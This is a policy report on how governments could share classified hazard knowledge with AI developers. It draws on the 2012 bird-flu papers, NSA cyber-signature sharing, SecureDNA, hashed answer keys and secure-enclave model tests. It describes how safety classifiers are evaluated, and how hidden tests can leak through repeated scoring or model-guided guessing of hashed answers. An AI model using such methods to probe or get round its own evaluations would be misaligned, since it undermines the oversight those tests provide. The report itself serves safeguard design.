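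Taken literally, Hersman's statement is too strong. By July 2026, when she made it, CAISI and UK AISI had been reporting weaknesses to AI companies for more than a year, and UK AISI's work with OpenAI was specifically about biological misuse. But she is mainly concerned with information about threats, such as how hostile groups or states try to acquire dangerous capabilities. She expects that information to stay behind "highly classified walls", and the public accounts support her on this point. Neither the rescinded 2024 plan nor the 2026 cyber order set up a regular way to tell developers what the government knows about people trying to make biological weapons.

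A government could still have given a company such a list in private. Anthropic revealed that it had NNSA's indicators only when it announced the nuclear classifier, about 16 months after the tests of Claude began.

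## The bird flu papers of 2012 and the failed plan for restricted sharing

In December 2011, the US government asked two scientific journals to leave key details out of papers about bird flu, and said it would find a way to get those details to qualified scientists. It never found one, and both papers appeared the following year. The recipients would have been flu researchers and health officials, but some of the same problems would come up if a government wanted to share hazardous biological findings with AI developers.

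### The two papers

The bird flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people, but nearly 60% of those with confirmed infections have died. In 2011, two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted its paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its to the American journal *Science*. The results might help health officials recognize a dangerous strain in nature, but they might also help someone make one.

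In October 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, reviewed the papers. Its acting chairman, Paul Keim, later described the review at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, published as *Biological Security* (2012). The members unanimously opposed full publication, and by a split vote they recommended publishing versions with key details removed.

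NIH announced on December 20 that its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), agreed. In the announcement, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the government asked the journals to print the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Meanwhile, it would work on "a mechanism to allow secure access" for people with a legitimate need.

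HHS could only ask the journals to remove the details, because it has no authority over them. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors agreed to consider doing so only if the flu researchers and health officials who needed the details could still get them. No channel for giving them that access existed yet.

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu scientists announced a 60-day pause in some of their research to allow time for discussion. The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva on February 16 and 17. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they favored extending the pause and publishing both papers in full later. The 22 included Fouchier and Kawaoka, who wanted their work published, and representatives of the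 US institute that had funded it.

At the government's request, NSABB reviewed revised versions of the papers on March 29 and 30. This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. HHS accepted the new advice in April. Kawaoka's paper came out in *Nature* in May, and Fouchier's came out in *Science* in June.

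### Why the board changed its mind

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) attributes the reversal partly to a lower estimate of the danger. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse of the research in the near term, and that the results might improve the monitoring of flu viruses. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect their people. The six dissenters thought someone could misuse Fouchier's results fairly soon, and doubted that health officials could do much with them in the near term.

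At the same meeting, the board asked about progress on the access mechanism, and officials said they had not found one but were still looking. If the board had again recommended removing the details, the scientists who needed them might not have received them. The board did not rank its reasons, so it is hard to tell how much this mattered.

Intelligence officials also gave the board a classified briefing. Keim told the senators that many members came away with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences. The briefing was at the Secret level, but the supporting information was classified at a higher level. Keim said the members, mostly academic scientists, "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith".

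Michael Osterholm, a board member, criticized the briefing in a letter to NIH. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the research, disagreed and said he trusted the director of national intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know. The board could judge the biology but had to accept the government's conclusion about who might misuse it. Anthropic likewise had to trust that NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators was complete.

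### Why the government could not set up the channel

HHS explored restricted access but rejected it as infeasible for these two papers, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service report. In its March 2012 findings, NSABB wrote only that a restricted-access mechanism raised complex questions, "many of them legal issues".

One problem was deciding who qualified to receive the details. The intended recipients included flu researchers and health officials in countries where H5N1 circulates, who might look for the same changes in local viruses. Leaving those officials out would lose much of the benefit, but the details would be hard to contain if the government included them all. Someone would also have to judge future applicants, store the details and penalize people who passed them on. Even a careful recipient might reveal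 the details by publishing research that built on them.

Before the Geneva meeting, *Nature*'s news blog expected the experts to discuss who might get the full papers on a "need-to-know" basis, according to KFF's *Two-Day WHO Meeting On Bird Flu To Release Statement*. The experts instead concluded that restricted access was impractical. No single agency could decide which of the world's flu scientists needed to know, as an agency can when the secrets are its own.

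Journals were not an obvious choice to run restricted sharing, because publishers are set up to distribute research and may lack the means or the wish to control which subscribers can read a passage. After the dispute, *Nature*'s editors said they would not remove key details from future papers or limit access to them. But the editors of *Science* supported an international system for sharing such details with people who needed them.

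#### Scientists in other countries

One of the two groups worked in the Netherlands, so the United States was proposing to restrict results that a foreign laboratory already had. The research also depended on virus samples that countries share through a WHO network. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which took effect in May 2011, laboratories that receive samples are expected to share the resulting benefits. A country might stop supplying samples if its scientists could not read the results.

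WHO warned on December 30, 2011, that the H5N1 research must not undermine the framework, which had taken years to negotiate. Keim told the senators that some international flu agreements were "very fragile", and that the intelligence community expected withholding the papers to damage those agreements. The United States could have offered the papers to scientists in the countries that supplied viruses, but it would have had to vet people in places where it had little power to punish a leak.

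#### Export control and freedom of information

American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and the government's control list includes dangerous pathogens. The rules exempt "fundamental research", which scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The Congressional Research Service explains that research loses this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. The scientists might then need a license to send their results abroad.

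Researchers might also need an export license to show the results to a foreign colleague in the same building, because the law treats this as a "deemed export". Violations can lead to fines or prison. A university that accepted restrictions on a flu project could therefore have had to keep some of its own staff away from it.

The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license for his manuscript. He received it in late April, according to a news summary from the Virtual Biosecurity Center. Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, write that the license requirement delayed publication and complicated the plan to remove details. An international channel would have had to satisfy the export laws of every country whose scientists sent or received the information.

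The Freedom of Information Act created another difficulty because anyone can use it to request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers properly classified information, but the details of the bird flu papers were unclassified. An agency that planned to distribute them would have needed either another exemption or an organization outside the government to hold them.

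Classifying the papers would have dealt with requests under the Act, but it would have cut off most of the people the channel was for. It was also hardly practical, since both groups had done the work in the open. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a later article on hazardous research, attributes the lack of a middle course to a 1985 presidential directive. Under the directive, agencies were to leave fundamental research unrestricted or, in rare cases, classify it. According to the article, this policy did not allow details to be removed from an unclassified paper unless the government invoked the export rules.

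### Whether the plan could ever have worked

The plan may have failed because it was impossible in principle. The findings were valuable mainly because many people in many countries could use them, and information shared that widely is unlikely to stay secret. In November 2012, NSABB was still reporting that no mechanism existed between open publication and measures such as classification. Both papers had been out for months by then, so the lack of time before publication cannot fully explain the failure.

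Later disputes ended in much the same way. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, a 2021 paper, lists cases involving the 1918 flu virus, H5N1, another bird flu strain and horsepox, and in all of them the editors or outside reviewers eventually decided in favor of publication. This could mean that restricted sharing does not work for biology, or only that nobody had built a system for it before the next paper arrived.

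The other explanation is that the government started too late. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board's review. NIH did not know how sensitive the results were until the groups had submitted their papers. Officials had 100 days between NIH's announcement in December and the board's second meeting to design a system that would work under the laws of several countries. Keim told the senators that, if he could do it again, he would have the risks reviewed long before a paper reached the board.

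The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal investment might overcome the obstacles. The government could have adapted its existing systems for storing other restricted documents and vetting researchers who wanted to handle certain pathogens. The Department of Homeland Security also restricted some unclassified biological research by agreeing on terms at the start. Daniel Gerstein, a senior department official, testified that its contracts typically let it object to publication and that it required university grantees to plan how they would protect any sensitive results.

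Agreements like these would miss some hazardous research, because many universities refuse money that comes with a right of government review, and some hazardous results surprise the scientists who obtain them. Homeland Security was also paying for research to meet its own needs, whereas NIH hoped the whole world would use the research it funded.

The late start explains fairly well why the government had nothing to offer in March 2012. An earlier start might have produced a channel for some of the people who wanted the details, but probably not for all of them. There was some disagreement about how much the world would have lost by limiting access in this way. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh, told the senators that the systems for monitoring bird flu analyzed very few genetic sequences in real time. If he was right, only a few laboratories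 could have used the details immediately. Fauci answered that the benefits of research build up over time, which favors letting many scientists see it. Proposals for restricted sharing have continued, and *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a recent article, again recommends secure platforms with different levels of access.

### If the recipients were a few AI companies

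Several of these obstacles would be smaller for AI developers. A government could identify a few companies, name the employees who may see the information and write penalties into a contract. The companies would have no scientific reason to publish the information. They would also need less detail. A flu laboratory needs the exact findings to look for them in a virus, while a developer mainly needs to know which subjects its safeguards should cover. An agency could give the developer a list derived from the classified information, as NNSA did for nuclear weapons.

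Countries that share virus samples would have less reason to object if scientists could still read the research and AI companies received only a guide to its dangers. They would have a stronger objection than in 2012 if the United States gave American businesses findings based on those samples but withheld the findings from the countries' own scientists.

Some of the legal problems would return. AI companies employ many people from abroad, and showing them controlled technical information could count as a deemed export. A company might have to withhold the list from some of its safeguards staff, unless the agency wrote it in terms general enough to fall outside the export rules. Someone could also request an unclassified list under the Freedom of Information Act. Classifying the list would prevent this, but would make it very hard for the company to use in a public product.

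The government would also have to decide which companies qualify. The largest American developers would be easy to include, but smaller companies, foreign ones and those that let anyone download their models would be harder. If only a few companies got the list, a user blocked by one company's safeguards could try another company's model.

A disagreement about what is dangerous would remain however few the recipients were. In its November 2012 report, NSABB proposed four signs that H5N1 research may need restricted distribution:

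- The virus could cause substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the findings with little further information and readily available skills and materials.

The board acknowledged that applying these signs takes judgment, and its own members had split 12 to 6 after reading the same paper. An AI company would have to accept the majority's answer and might not know that the vote was close. AI also affects the last of the four signs, because a model that can explain difficult laboratory work may reduce the skill a person needs. Reviewers might have to reconsider findings they once thought only a few experts could misuse, including some that journals published years ago.

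## Classified cyber-threat signatures given to internet providers

In 2011, the National Security Agency (NSA) began supplying secret information about hackers to help internet providers block attacks on American defense contractors. As with the nuclear classifier, a government used what it knew to improve a filter that a private company ran. But in this case, someone measured how much the secret information added, which was apparently very little.

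A threat signature is a pattern, such as the address of a malicious website or a distinctive piece of a harmful file, that lets software recognize a known attack.

### How the pilot worked

The voluntary pilot began in May 2011, according to the Benton Institute's *NSA allies with Internet carriers to thwart cyber attacks against defense firms*, a summary of a press report. Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012) reports that 17 contractors took part. They included Lockheed Martin, which had just disclosed a "significant and tenacious attack" on its network.

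The Department of Homeland Security's *National Cyber Security Division Joint Cybersecurity Services Pilot (JCSP)* (2012), a privacy assessment of the arrangement that replaced the pilot, explains how the pilot worked. The Defense Department gave classified threat information directly to the providers, which used it to quarantine incoming emails that matched a signature and to block contractors' computers from connecting to known malicious websites. Blocking these connections can help even after an attack has succeeded, because harmful software often has to contact its makers for instructions.

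A contractor protected this way received filtered traffic and did not need to see the signatures. When a signature triggered an alert, the provider told the contractor as much as their commercial agreement and the security rules allowed. The pilot had a second route, in which the NSA gave signatures directly to contractors.

The NSA presumably kept the signatures secret because an attacker who learned that the agency knew about a website could move to another one, and might also work out how the agency had found the first. The providers therefore had to use cleared staff and protected systems. NNSA avoided this requirement by writing its nuclear indicators at a level it could share with Anthropic. The internet providers show that a company can also run a filter containing classified information on commercial traffic, provided it keeps the filter's contents secure. An AI developer could in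 principle do the same with a classifier, although reading a long conversation takes far more computing power than matching an address.

The scheme raised privacy concerns because the NSA is a spy agency and the traffic was domestic. The privacy group EPIC sued for records about the scheme. It reports that the documents it obtained cited a Bush-era presidential directive as one source of authority. Under the January 2012 arrangement, the providers scanned the traffic and, with a contractor's permission, could tell the government that a signature had matched. This protected the contents of the traffic but gave officials little information about which signatures were useful.

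When the arrangement ended, participants also had to return or destroy everything the government had given them. If NNSA's agreement with Anthropic has a similar clause, the agency could have demanded its indicators back after the February 2026 order.

### How much the secret signatures added

The Defense Department was enthusiastic at first. In August 2011, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn called intelligence the "special sauce" in the companies' defenses, according to *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses* (2011), a report by the military's news service, DVIDS. He said the pilot had already blocked hundreds of attempted intrusions and turned up hundreds of new signatures.

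Carnegie Mellon University then evaluated the pilot for the department. According to ExecutiveGov, The Washington Post reported in January 2012 that only two of 52 detected cases of malicious activity resulted from NSA data that the companies did not already have.

The figure comes from the press because the department had not released the study. A University of Maryland (2012) blog note from the same month described the report as unreleased and said that sharing data with the department had given industry "very little extra edge". In March, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012), Senator Carl Levin said Carnegie Mellon had concluded that the NSA provided few signatures the companies did not already know. Levin did not mention the two cases or the 52, so his statement supports the general finding but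 not the exact numbers.

Lynn's claim and the evaluation could both be accurate because they concern different measures of success. Stopping an intrusion could count as a success for the pilot even if the contractor's own filter would have stopped it. The evaluation apparently measured whether anyone would have caught the attack without the NSA's data, which is a much harder test for the pilot to pass.

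Two cases are also too few for a precise estimate. If the 52 were a random sample of similar attacks, the true share that depended on the NSA could be between about 0.5% and 13% (a 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported figures). The count includes only detected attacks and gives each the same weight. If one of the two cases was an attempt to steal the design of a fighter aircraft, the NSA's contribution mattered far more than the 4% figure suggests.

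The pilot included the largest American weapons makers, which had strong defenses and years of experience with foreign hackers. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the study, companies with less advanced defenses could benefit more, and the study found that internet carriers could be trusted with NSA data. The pilot may therefore have been a poor test of how much the signatures could help, but a better test of whether the method was safe.

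According to Levin, contractors had often detected advanced threats without signatures, using methods the NSA probably did not know. Signatures can recognize only attacks that someone has already seen, but a company that knows how its network normally behaves may notice a new one. The NSA might have learned as much from the contractors as it taught them.

#### The officials' reply

Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief cyber official, told Reuters that the pilot had shown it could provide "some additional measure of protection". He called the method one more tool for managing risk and did not claim it was perfect. He also said the Carnegie Mellon study had revealed some challenges, and that the department would use its lessons to improve the program.

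General Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, acknowledged initial shortcomings in how the government shared the data, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD How To Better*. He said officials had since applied the lessons and that industry benefited because it doesn't always see an attack coming.

These replies are reasonable, but they do not contradict the finding. A tool that catches only a few additional attacks can still be worth having, depending on how serious those attacks are and what the tool costs. If the problem was slow or clumsy sharing, a later count should have shown the NSA's data contributing more.

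### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The government had already decided in November 2011 to continue the pilot for at least 120 days. On January 15, 2012, Homeland Security took over the relationship with the providers, supported by the Defense Department and the NSA. The program later became Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS). In February 2013, President Obama ordered Homeland Security to extend it to all 16 sectors the government considers critical infrastructure, including energy, banking, hospitals and water.

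The expansion went slowly. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) found that 40 organizations were participating by May 2014. As of March, participants came from only three of the 16 sectors: the defense industry, energy and communications. Only two providers were offering the service, and Homeland Security had not added another since February 2013.

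Twenty-two companies had signed agreements to become providers or to use the indicators on their own networks, but most lacked the necessary security. They needed cleared staff, approved facilities and a system that could hold information classified up to Top Secret. Vetting could take eight months, and Homeland Security said it had too few experts to vet many companies at once and was hiring more.

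The business arrangements also discouraged growth. Homeland Security relied mainly on the providers to find customers, but a provider had little reason to pay for a secure system until it had enough customers to cover the cost. Both existing providers thought the department should do more to promote the scheme. An AI developer would not have to find customers for its safeguards, but it would face the same expense and delay if it had to run a classifier containing secrets.

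#### Indicators that were available elsewhere

The inspector general also reported that Homeland Security sent the providers an average of 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One provider said some were redundant, the format varied, and most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. This was only one provider's opinion, but it agrees with the Carnegie Mellon finding from two years earlier.

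Homeland Security could not check the complaint because the team that sent out the indicators, which reviewed them by hand, could not confirm their accuracy or tell which were unique to ECS. The department was therefore paying for secure facilities and months of vetting without knowing how much of the information it sent needed that protection.

The inspector general recommended a system to manage and analyze the indicators. Homeland Security replied that it had installed one in May 2014, and the inspector general closed the recommendation after documents showed that the system could process both classified and unclassified indicators. Such a system may not show whether anyone else already has a given indicator.

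The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found a similar problem in a related system that protects the government's own networks. Its January 2016 report, *Information Security*, concluded that the system was not meeting all of its objectives. The Department of Homeland Security could not describe the system's value because its performance measures did not gauge how well the system worked.

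#### What the NSA offers now

It is unclear whether ECS still operates, but the NSA now offers defense contractors a similar service directly. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, any company with a defense contract or access to non-public Defense Department information can enroll. The service includes a filter that stops computers from reaching malicious websites and uses "unique, non-public indicators" that come partly from the agency's electronic spying.

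NSA's *Cybersecurity Services* (2024) states that the filter had blocked 4 billion instances of malicious or suspicious activity, more than 140 million of them because of indicators the agency provided. That share, about 3.5%, is not really comparable to the similar share of 2 in 52 from the original pilot, because one infected computer can try to reach the same website thousands of times, which makes the number of blocks a poor measure of the number of attacks. The NSA also did not report how many of the 140 million blocks another company's indicators would have produced anyway.

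### The same measurement for the nuclear classifier

The pilot suggests that a useful test of any safeguard built with government secrets is how many of its detections depend on something only the government knew. Anthropic has not published such a figure for its nuclear classifier. The 94.8% detection rate in its own test does not show how much worse the classifier would have done without NNSA's list.

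The figure is easier to obtain for cyber-threat signatures than for nuclear indicators. If the NSA supplies the address of a malicious website, a contractor can check whether the address was already on its own list. A nuclear indicator is a description that requires interpretation, and a classifier built without it might still flag the same conversation for another reason. To obtain the figure, a developer would therefore have to build the classifier with and without the government's list and run both versions on the same test conversations.

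The people who build the version without the list should not have seen it. They could use published literature and advice from nuclear experts who have no access to classified information. Anthropic's team would find it hard to build such a version after months of working with the indicators. Another company approaching NNSA for the first time could do this more easily, because it could finish its own classifier and set a copy aside before receiving the list.

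Both versions should use the same underlying AI model and have the same false positive rate. Otherwise, one might catch more of the concerning conversations simply because it flags more conversations overall. The test conversations should not come from the list, since that would favor the version built with it. NNSA could ask weapons experts who did not write the indicators to prepare and label the conversations.

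Suppose the test included 200 concerning conversations and produced these invented results.

| | Caught without the list | Missed without the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught with the list | 170 | 16 | 186 |
| Missed with the list | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The list raises the detection rate from 87% to 93%. The classifier caught 186 conversations with NNSA's list, including 16 (about 9%) that it would have missed without it. The comparable figure in the pilot was 2 in 52. The list also made the classifier miss four conversations it would otherwise have caught, which could happen if the developer had to make it less sensitive to other subjects to keep the false positive rate the same.

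The test would need to be fairly large. If the list made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur by chance about 1% of the time. With 60 concerning conversations and similar rates, the split might be 5 to 1, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. If the true benefit were as small as in the cyber pilot, even 200 concerning conversations might not be enough.

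NNSA and the developer could publish the totals without revealing the indicators or the test conversations. They would have to be more careful with results by subject, which might show weapons builders where public knowledge falls short. The experts could also rate how much each conversation would help someone build a weapon, since a list that adds only a few detections may still be valuable if it catches the most dangerous conversations.

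NNSA also corrected Anthropic's labels. If only one version used those corrections, this comparison would not measure how much the corrections alone helped. A developer could build a third version with the agency's corrections but without its list of indicators. If it did nearly as well as the version with both, the agency could help other companies mainly by checking their labels and would have less need to share the list.

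## Checking against a hidden list in DNA screening and sealed model tests

The internet providers in the NSA's pilot had to hold its secret signatures to use them, which required cleared staff and protected systems. Cryptography can avoid this by letting one party check an item against another's list without seeing the list or showing the item to the list's owner. SecureDNA, a free system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, works this way. Researchers have also proposed or tried related methods for measuring what AI models know.

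### Why a list of DNA hazards is sensitive

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies. An order is a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which the company can compare with known hazards before making the DNA. Companies have usually checked whether orders resemble the genomes of dangerous organisms. SecureDNA explains on its project page that so many harmless sequences resemble dangerous ones that experts must examine flagged orders one by one, and that the cost has deterred some companies from taking part. The hazard database also has to be public, so adding a new threat would give a blueprint to anyone looking for one.

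For example, if the US government had wanted DNA companies to screen for the bird flu findings in early 2012, it would have had to send them the details it was asking two journals to remove.

The orders are sensitive too. A customer's sequence may be a valuable trade secret, so DNA companies cannot simply forward every order to a central office that holds the list.

### How SecureDNA finds a match

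A toy example with words shows the method. Suppose an engraving shop will engrave any text except the few words on a secret list, one of which is TEAPOT. A customer orders MY GREEN TEAPOT. The shop removes the spaces and cuts the text into every overlapping run of six letters: MYGREE, YGREEN, GREENT and so on, up to TEAPOT. It then checks each of the eight pieces against the list.

The shop uses a public rule to turn each piece into a number. A secret key then transforms that number into another one, and the list contains only transformed numbers. Two servers each hold part of the key, so nobody has all of it. In this example the key is 6, the sum of the servers' shares, 2 and 4. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 3⁵ = 243 becomes 13.

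| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn TEAPOT into a number | Shop | Public rule | 3 |
| Disguise it with a random number, 5 | Shop | 3⁵ | 13 |
| Apply the first share of the key | Server A | 13² | 8 |
| Apply the second share | Server B | 13⁴ | 18 |
| Combine the two answers | Shop | 8 × 18 | 6 |
| Remove the disguise | Shop | 6⁹ | 16 |
| Look up the result | Database | Is 16 on the list? | Yes |

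The last calculation works because raising to the power 9 undoes raising to the power 5 for these numbers. The result is the same as applying the whole key directly to TEAPOT, since 3⁶ also leaves a remainder of 16. But the servers received only 13, and the shop would pick a different random number next time. The database holds the number 16 but not the word it represents. The shop learns that TEAPOT is on the list and that its other seven pieces are not, but it learns nothing about the rest of the list.

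With numbers this small, anyone could work backwards. SecureDNA uses numbers so large that mathematicians know no practical way to do this. It also splits the key so that a set number of servers can complete the calculation even if others are offline.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), an independent study, describes the same sequence of steps for a real order. The machine or company making the DNA necessarily sees the order, but the keyservers and the database do not. A separate procedure handles exemptions. The study found a weakness in how parts of the system confirm each other's identity, but did not break the cryptography.

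SecureDNA screens orders of 30 letters or more in near real time. Its developers tested its performance, including how well it avoided flagging harmless DNA, on 67 million letters of synthesized DNA. Exact matching should raise few false alarms because there are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of 30 letters. If the list held a billion of them (an invented figure), 67 million random sequences of that length would have only about a 6% chance of producing at least one accidental match. But real DNA is not random, and harmless organisms share some sequences with dangerous ones, so the people who compile the list must still choose its entries carefully.

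### Who still holds the knowledge

SecureDNA aims to block only a few essential pieces of each hazard, along with sequences predicted to work the same way. Curators have to decide which pieces are essential and which variants would work, which takes the kind of expertise the system is meant to keep from everyone else. The cryptography hides their knowledge from DNA companies and customers but doesn't reduce how much of it they need.

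Hiding the list also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside biologists can read a public list and point out a missing hazard or a harmless sequence included by mistake, but with a hidden list they can see only which orders it blocks. Anthropic is in a similar position with NNSA's risk indicators, except that it can read them.

A government could in principle add a classified entry to such a list without showing it to the curators. It would disguise the entry, have the keyservers process it, remove the disguise and send the database only the result. Officials would first have to decide that the transformed entry reveals nothing classified. They would also have to accept that a customer whose order is refused learns that something in it is on the list. The nuclear secrecy rules forbid officials to confirm secrets in conversation, and officials might not want software to confirm them either.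 SecureDNA limits how quickly users can send queries, which reduces how much anyone can learn this way.

### Hashed answer keys

An AI developer might want to test its model on dangerous questions without having the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test with readable questions and hashed answers. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code that nobody can practically reverse. Websites check passwords in much the same way, by storing the password's code and comparing it with the code of whatever the user types.

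Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor collects the questions and hashes, then sends each expert the other experts' questions without the answers. The experts answer the ones they can and return their answers hashed in the same way. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree, and publishes the rest. The auditor can therefore check that the experts agree without reading any answers. A developer who later gives the questions to a model can hash its answers and count how many match the experts' hashes.

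#### Guessing the answers

The hash changes completely if the answer changes by one character. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", a model that answers "Canberra, Australia" instead of "Canberra" gets no credit. Questions therefore need a single, unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.

Answers also have to be hard to guess. If the answer is yes or no, anyone can hash both words and see which code matches. Bricman proposes making the hash slow, and gives settings at which one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. Trying all of the roughly 200 national capitals would then take a little over three hours. Trying 10,000 possible answers would take about a week, or about ten minutes with 1,000 cores. Bricman also mixes the question into each hash, so an attacker has to start again with every question.

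AI models weaken this defense because they can suggest the most likely answers first. A model that is usually wrong on the first attempt may still produce the right answer within a hundred attempts, and an attacker could check those in under two hours. Bricman replies that such a model must already have had some of the knowledge, and that the aim is only to make guessing take too much effort to be worthwhile. That reply is fair for moderately sensitive subjects, but for the most dangerous ones, learning which of a hundred plausible answers is correct could be exactly the help an attacker needs.

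Publishing only the number of correct answers would not solve the problem. Someone could submit a full set of answers, change one and submit it again. If the score falls, the original answer was right. Bricman considers this obstacle hard to overcome.

#### Other problems with published questions

Readers can also see the questions, which may point them to subjects they had not considered. Bricman suggests adding less important questions as decoys, but these make the score harder to interpret. If only 10 of 100 questions concern serious dangers, a model could score 90 while missing all 10, or score 10 by answering only those correctly. Hiding the questions as well would make the test hard to run.

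The method also relies on developers to report their scores honestly, because nobody else has to see the model's answers. Bricman thinks cryptographic proofs might one day let developers show that they ran the test properly, but in 2023 he considered the tools immature.

A government would have further reasons to avoid this method for classified answers. It could not retract a published hash, and faster computers would make guessing easier every year. Anyone who already suspected the correct answer, including a foreign weapons program, could also use the hash to confirm it.

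### Tests inside sealed hardware

A secure enclave keeps both the questions and the answers private. It is a protected part of a computer chip where programs can run hidden from the computer's owner. According to Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, even the operating system cannot read the enclave's memory, and the usual tools for inspecting a running program are switched off. The chip can also produce a signed "attestation", which proves that the enclave is running the expected, unaltered code.

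A developer can therefore load its model into an enclave, and an evaluator can load a secret test. The program they have agreed on runs the test and releases only the results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype, built on AWS hardware, that would also publish signed results in a public registry. Users could then check that the model they were using had passed a particular audit.

#### The 2024 pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic

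OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with private data, tested this approach in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used only public material. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for UK AISI's confidential tests.

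A researcher wrote the evaluation program using mock versions of the model and data. Both organizations then reviewed the program and its rules on inputs and outputs, and signed their approval. The enclave received the model and data over encrypted connections, ran the program and sent the results to the researcher. It then shut down and erased what remained.

Drawing up and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the computers. They spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run, which was what Trask and colleagues had set out to measure. This review is essential because an enclave runs any program the parties approve, including one that prints the secret test. With classified questions, a security officer would probably need far longer than half an hour to rule that out.

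The pilot showed that two organizations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave, but not that the enclave could protect a valuable model or a dangerous test, since nobody had a reason to attack it. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warn that large models need many chips, and that the timing of signals between the chips might reveal information about the model.

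#### The 2026 pilots with Gemini

Two tests announced in August 2026 used material that its owners wanted to protect. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 pilot had provided useful feedback but not reached the "central milestone" of protecting both sides' confidential assets.

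| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, in place of an Anthropic model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Test material | Five rows of public biology data | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Evaluator | A researcher in the joint project | AVERI, then Singapore's institute |
| Did either side have something to protect? | No | Yes, both did |

MLCommons is an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, and AVERI is a nonprofit that works on independent AI audits. The evaluators could not see Gemini's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Google could not see the prompts or Gemini's responses.

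Google mainly wanted to keep test questions from leaking into later training, which would make scores meaningless. Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that contracts and promises not to log prompts had previously kept outside tests confidential. They expect the technical protection to matter more for sensitive evaluations, such as those on cybersecurity or those run by government bodies.

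The tests ran on Google's own cloud. The attestation is meant to make this acceptable by letting an evaluator check what the enclave is running without trusting Google. But the evaluator still has to trust the chip's design and whoever checks the signatures, and researchers have found ways to extract data from earlier generations of secure hardware. An agency with weapons secrets might reasonably refuse to put them on equipment owned by the company it is testing.

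#### What a score reveals

The owner of a secret test also has to consider what the scores reveal about the questions. One score out of 100 reveals very little, but a series can reveal more. Suppose a developer tests a model, retrains it without any material on one topic, and sees its score fall from 62 to 41. About 20 of the questions probably depended on that topic, and the developer could repeat the process with other topics.

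The evaluator can limit the number of runs, round the scores or release only a pass or fail result, but each measure also withholds information that would help the developer fix its safeguards. Even an exact score has the same limits as the "high-level metrics" that NNSA shared with Anthropic.

Some hidden tests do not need an enclave. NIST began offering voluntary tests on hidden data in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that the first three tasks involve analyzing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The data stay in a "sequestered" environment, so developers cannot train on them beforehand.

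### Why conversations are harder to check

SecureDNA can compare an order with its list because a piece of DNA is either on the list or not. But people can ask the same question about a weapon in many ways, and the same words can be harmless in one conversation and alarming in another. A hidden list of phrases would flag some harmless conversations and miss most of the ones that matter, just as the list in the engraving example would miss an order for POT FOR TEA.

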